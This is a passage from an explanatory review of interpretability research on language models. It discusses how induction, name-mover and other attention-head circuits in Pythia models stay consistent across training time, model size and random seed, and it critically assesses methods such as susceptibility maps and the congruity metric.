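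Abilities and the types of head that seem to support them appeared at similar token counts across model sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and learned to name a later year immediately afterward. Name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned to identify indirect objects. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn sooner. For example, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned to identify indirect objects at about the same pace as the one with 160 million. As with previous-token heads, these token counts may be specific to Pythia's training recipe.

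Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" stopped doing this, while a head in another layer began to do it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

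To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the final Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects. Induction heads and, in most sizes, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name movers away from "John" and towards "Mary". Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of "John". For each step, they measured the damage from disabling the heads responsible as a percentage of the damage from disabling everything that could have fed into that step. This percentage stayed fairly steady through training and was generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It was above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads.

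This is good evidence for weak universality across training time, because a switch to an unrelated algorithm should have lowered the ratios. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is complete, since a ratio of 50% means other components could contribute as much. Tigges and colleagues also selected the heads again at each checkpoint, by their behaviour and by whether the model did worse without them, so the result shows that some heads always fill these roles, but they may be different heads at different checkpoints. They ran this test only on the indirect-object task, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

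The suite they used has one run per size, so they could compare model sizes and training times but not seeds. For instance, the larger models' circuits had duplicate-token heads, but the circuit in Pythia-160M did not. This could be an effect of size, or another seed of Pythia-160M might have them. Trott's nine seeds per size help separate the effects of size and seed for previous-token heads, but not for the rest of the circuit.

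The size of a circuit is also a poor guide to its algorithm. The number of components in a circuit correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9 across all four tasks, even though the steps for identifying indirect objects stayed much the same.

### Comparing seeds by how they respond to data

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They measured each head's susceptibility to a token in context by slightly perturbing the head's weights many times and checking whether the changes that raised the overall loss also tended to make that token less likely. If so, the head probably helps to predict the token. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head, and they used UMAP to plot tokens with similar numbers close together on a flat map.

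Networks can be compared this way without matching their heads, because reordering the heads reorders the 16 numbers but doesn't change the distances between tokens. In all four seeds, tokens of the same kind, such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases, tended to fall in the same parts of the map. The maps also developed similarly during training, with some differences.

The evidence is mostly visual, and Wang and colleagues studied one seed much more closely than the others. In that seed, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variance at the end of training. This direction mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole promote or suppress a token, so maps from different seeds could look alike even if the individual heads had different roles. A stronger test would remove this direction and then correlate the distances between tokens across seeds.

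### Seeds that split into two groups

Training runs of the same model that differ only in random seed sometimes fall into distinct groups rather than varying around a typical outcome. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well, others mostly failed, and few were in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so the split was not just a result of marking each answer right or wrong.

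One-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, regardless of model width. Above a minimum size, successful runs appeared abruptly, and their share then grew gradually as models got larger. A chart with one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump where only the probability of success is changing. Suppose 30% of small models and 70% of large ones learn a skill. If researchers train one of each, there is a 49% chance that only the large one succeeds, a 42% chance that both succeed or both fail, and a 9% chance that only the small one succeeds.

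They found a similar split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training from 80 seeds on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, one group of runs scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When MMLU made up 20% or more of the data, all 80 runs scored about 25% or better, as did the 1.5-billion-parameter version with 10%. These 80 runs shared most of their starting weights, so fully independent runs might vary more.

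Zhao and colleagues measured performance but not circuits, so two successful runs might use different algorithms, and a failed run might contain most of a successful run's circuit. Trott suggests a link between this split and the two layers in which Pythia-14M's previous-token heads formed, but both groups of Pythia seeds had the heads. When seeds split like this, an average can describe a network that no run produces, so it is better to report the share of runs in each group and study each group's circuits separately.

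### Checking a small model's algorithm in a larger one

Researchers would like to interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one, but the large one has more heads and a wider residual stream, so its units can't be paired one to one with the small model's. Tigges and colleagues match roles instead. To check the account of how models identify indirect objects in a larger model, researchers can score every head for name-moving behaviour, disable all the high-scoring heads together so that none can compensate for the others, and measure how much of the effect passes through them. They can use an equal number of random heads as a control, and they should report the share of the effect that the named roles don't explain.

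An algorithm may also produce a particular pattern in the outputs. A researcher who suspects that a larger network adds numbers with the Pizza algorithm can check whether the network's scores weaken for nearly opposite pairs. This check doesn't require access to individual units, but it can only rule an algorithm out.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. If two models share an algorithm, a model should be about as similar to the other model as to its own variants. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the fractions of trials in which models 1 and 2 are at least as similar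 to their own variants as to each other. The score, called congruity, is

$$1-|q_1+q_2-1|.$$

It is 1 if both fractions are one half, and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore also reflects how different two algorithms are.

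Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying indirect objects, a task for which earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the families. They counted Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B as equivalent, in agreement with Tigges and colleagues, and concluded that interpreting the smaller model would have been enough.

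That conclusion is too strong. To make the variants, they had to know which components were outside the circuit in both models, so the test still required searching for a circuit in the larger one. Also, if the alterations barely change a model's activations, the model will always be closer to its own variants, and congruity will be 0 even if the two models share an algorithm. Finally, models in one family share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A useful control would be two models from the same family that are known to solve a task differently, such as a successful and a failed seed from an experiment like that of Zhao and colleagues. If congruity were high for that pair too, it would reflect shared training data and design more than a shared algorithm.
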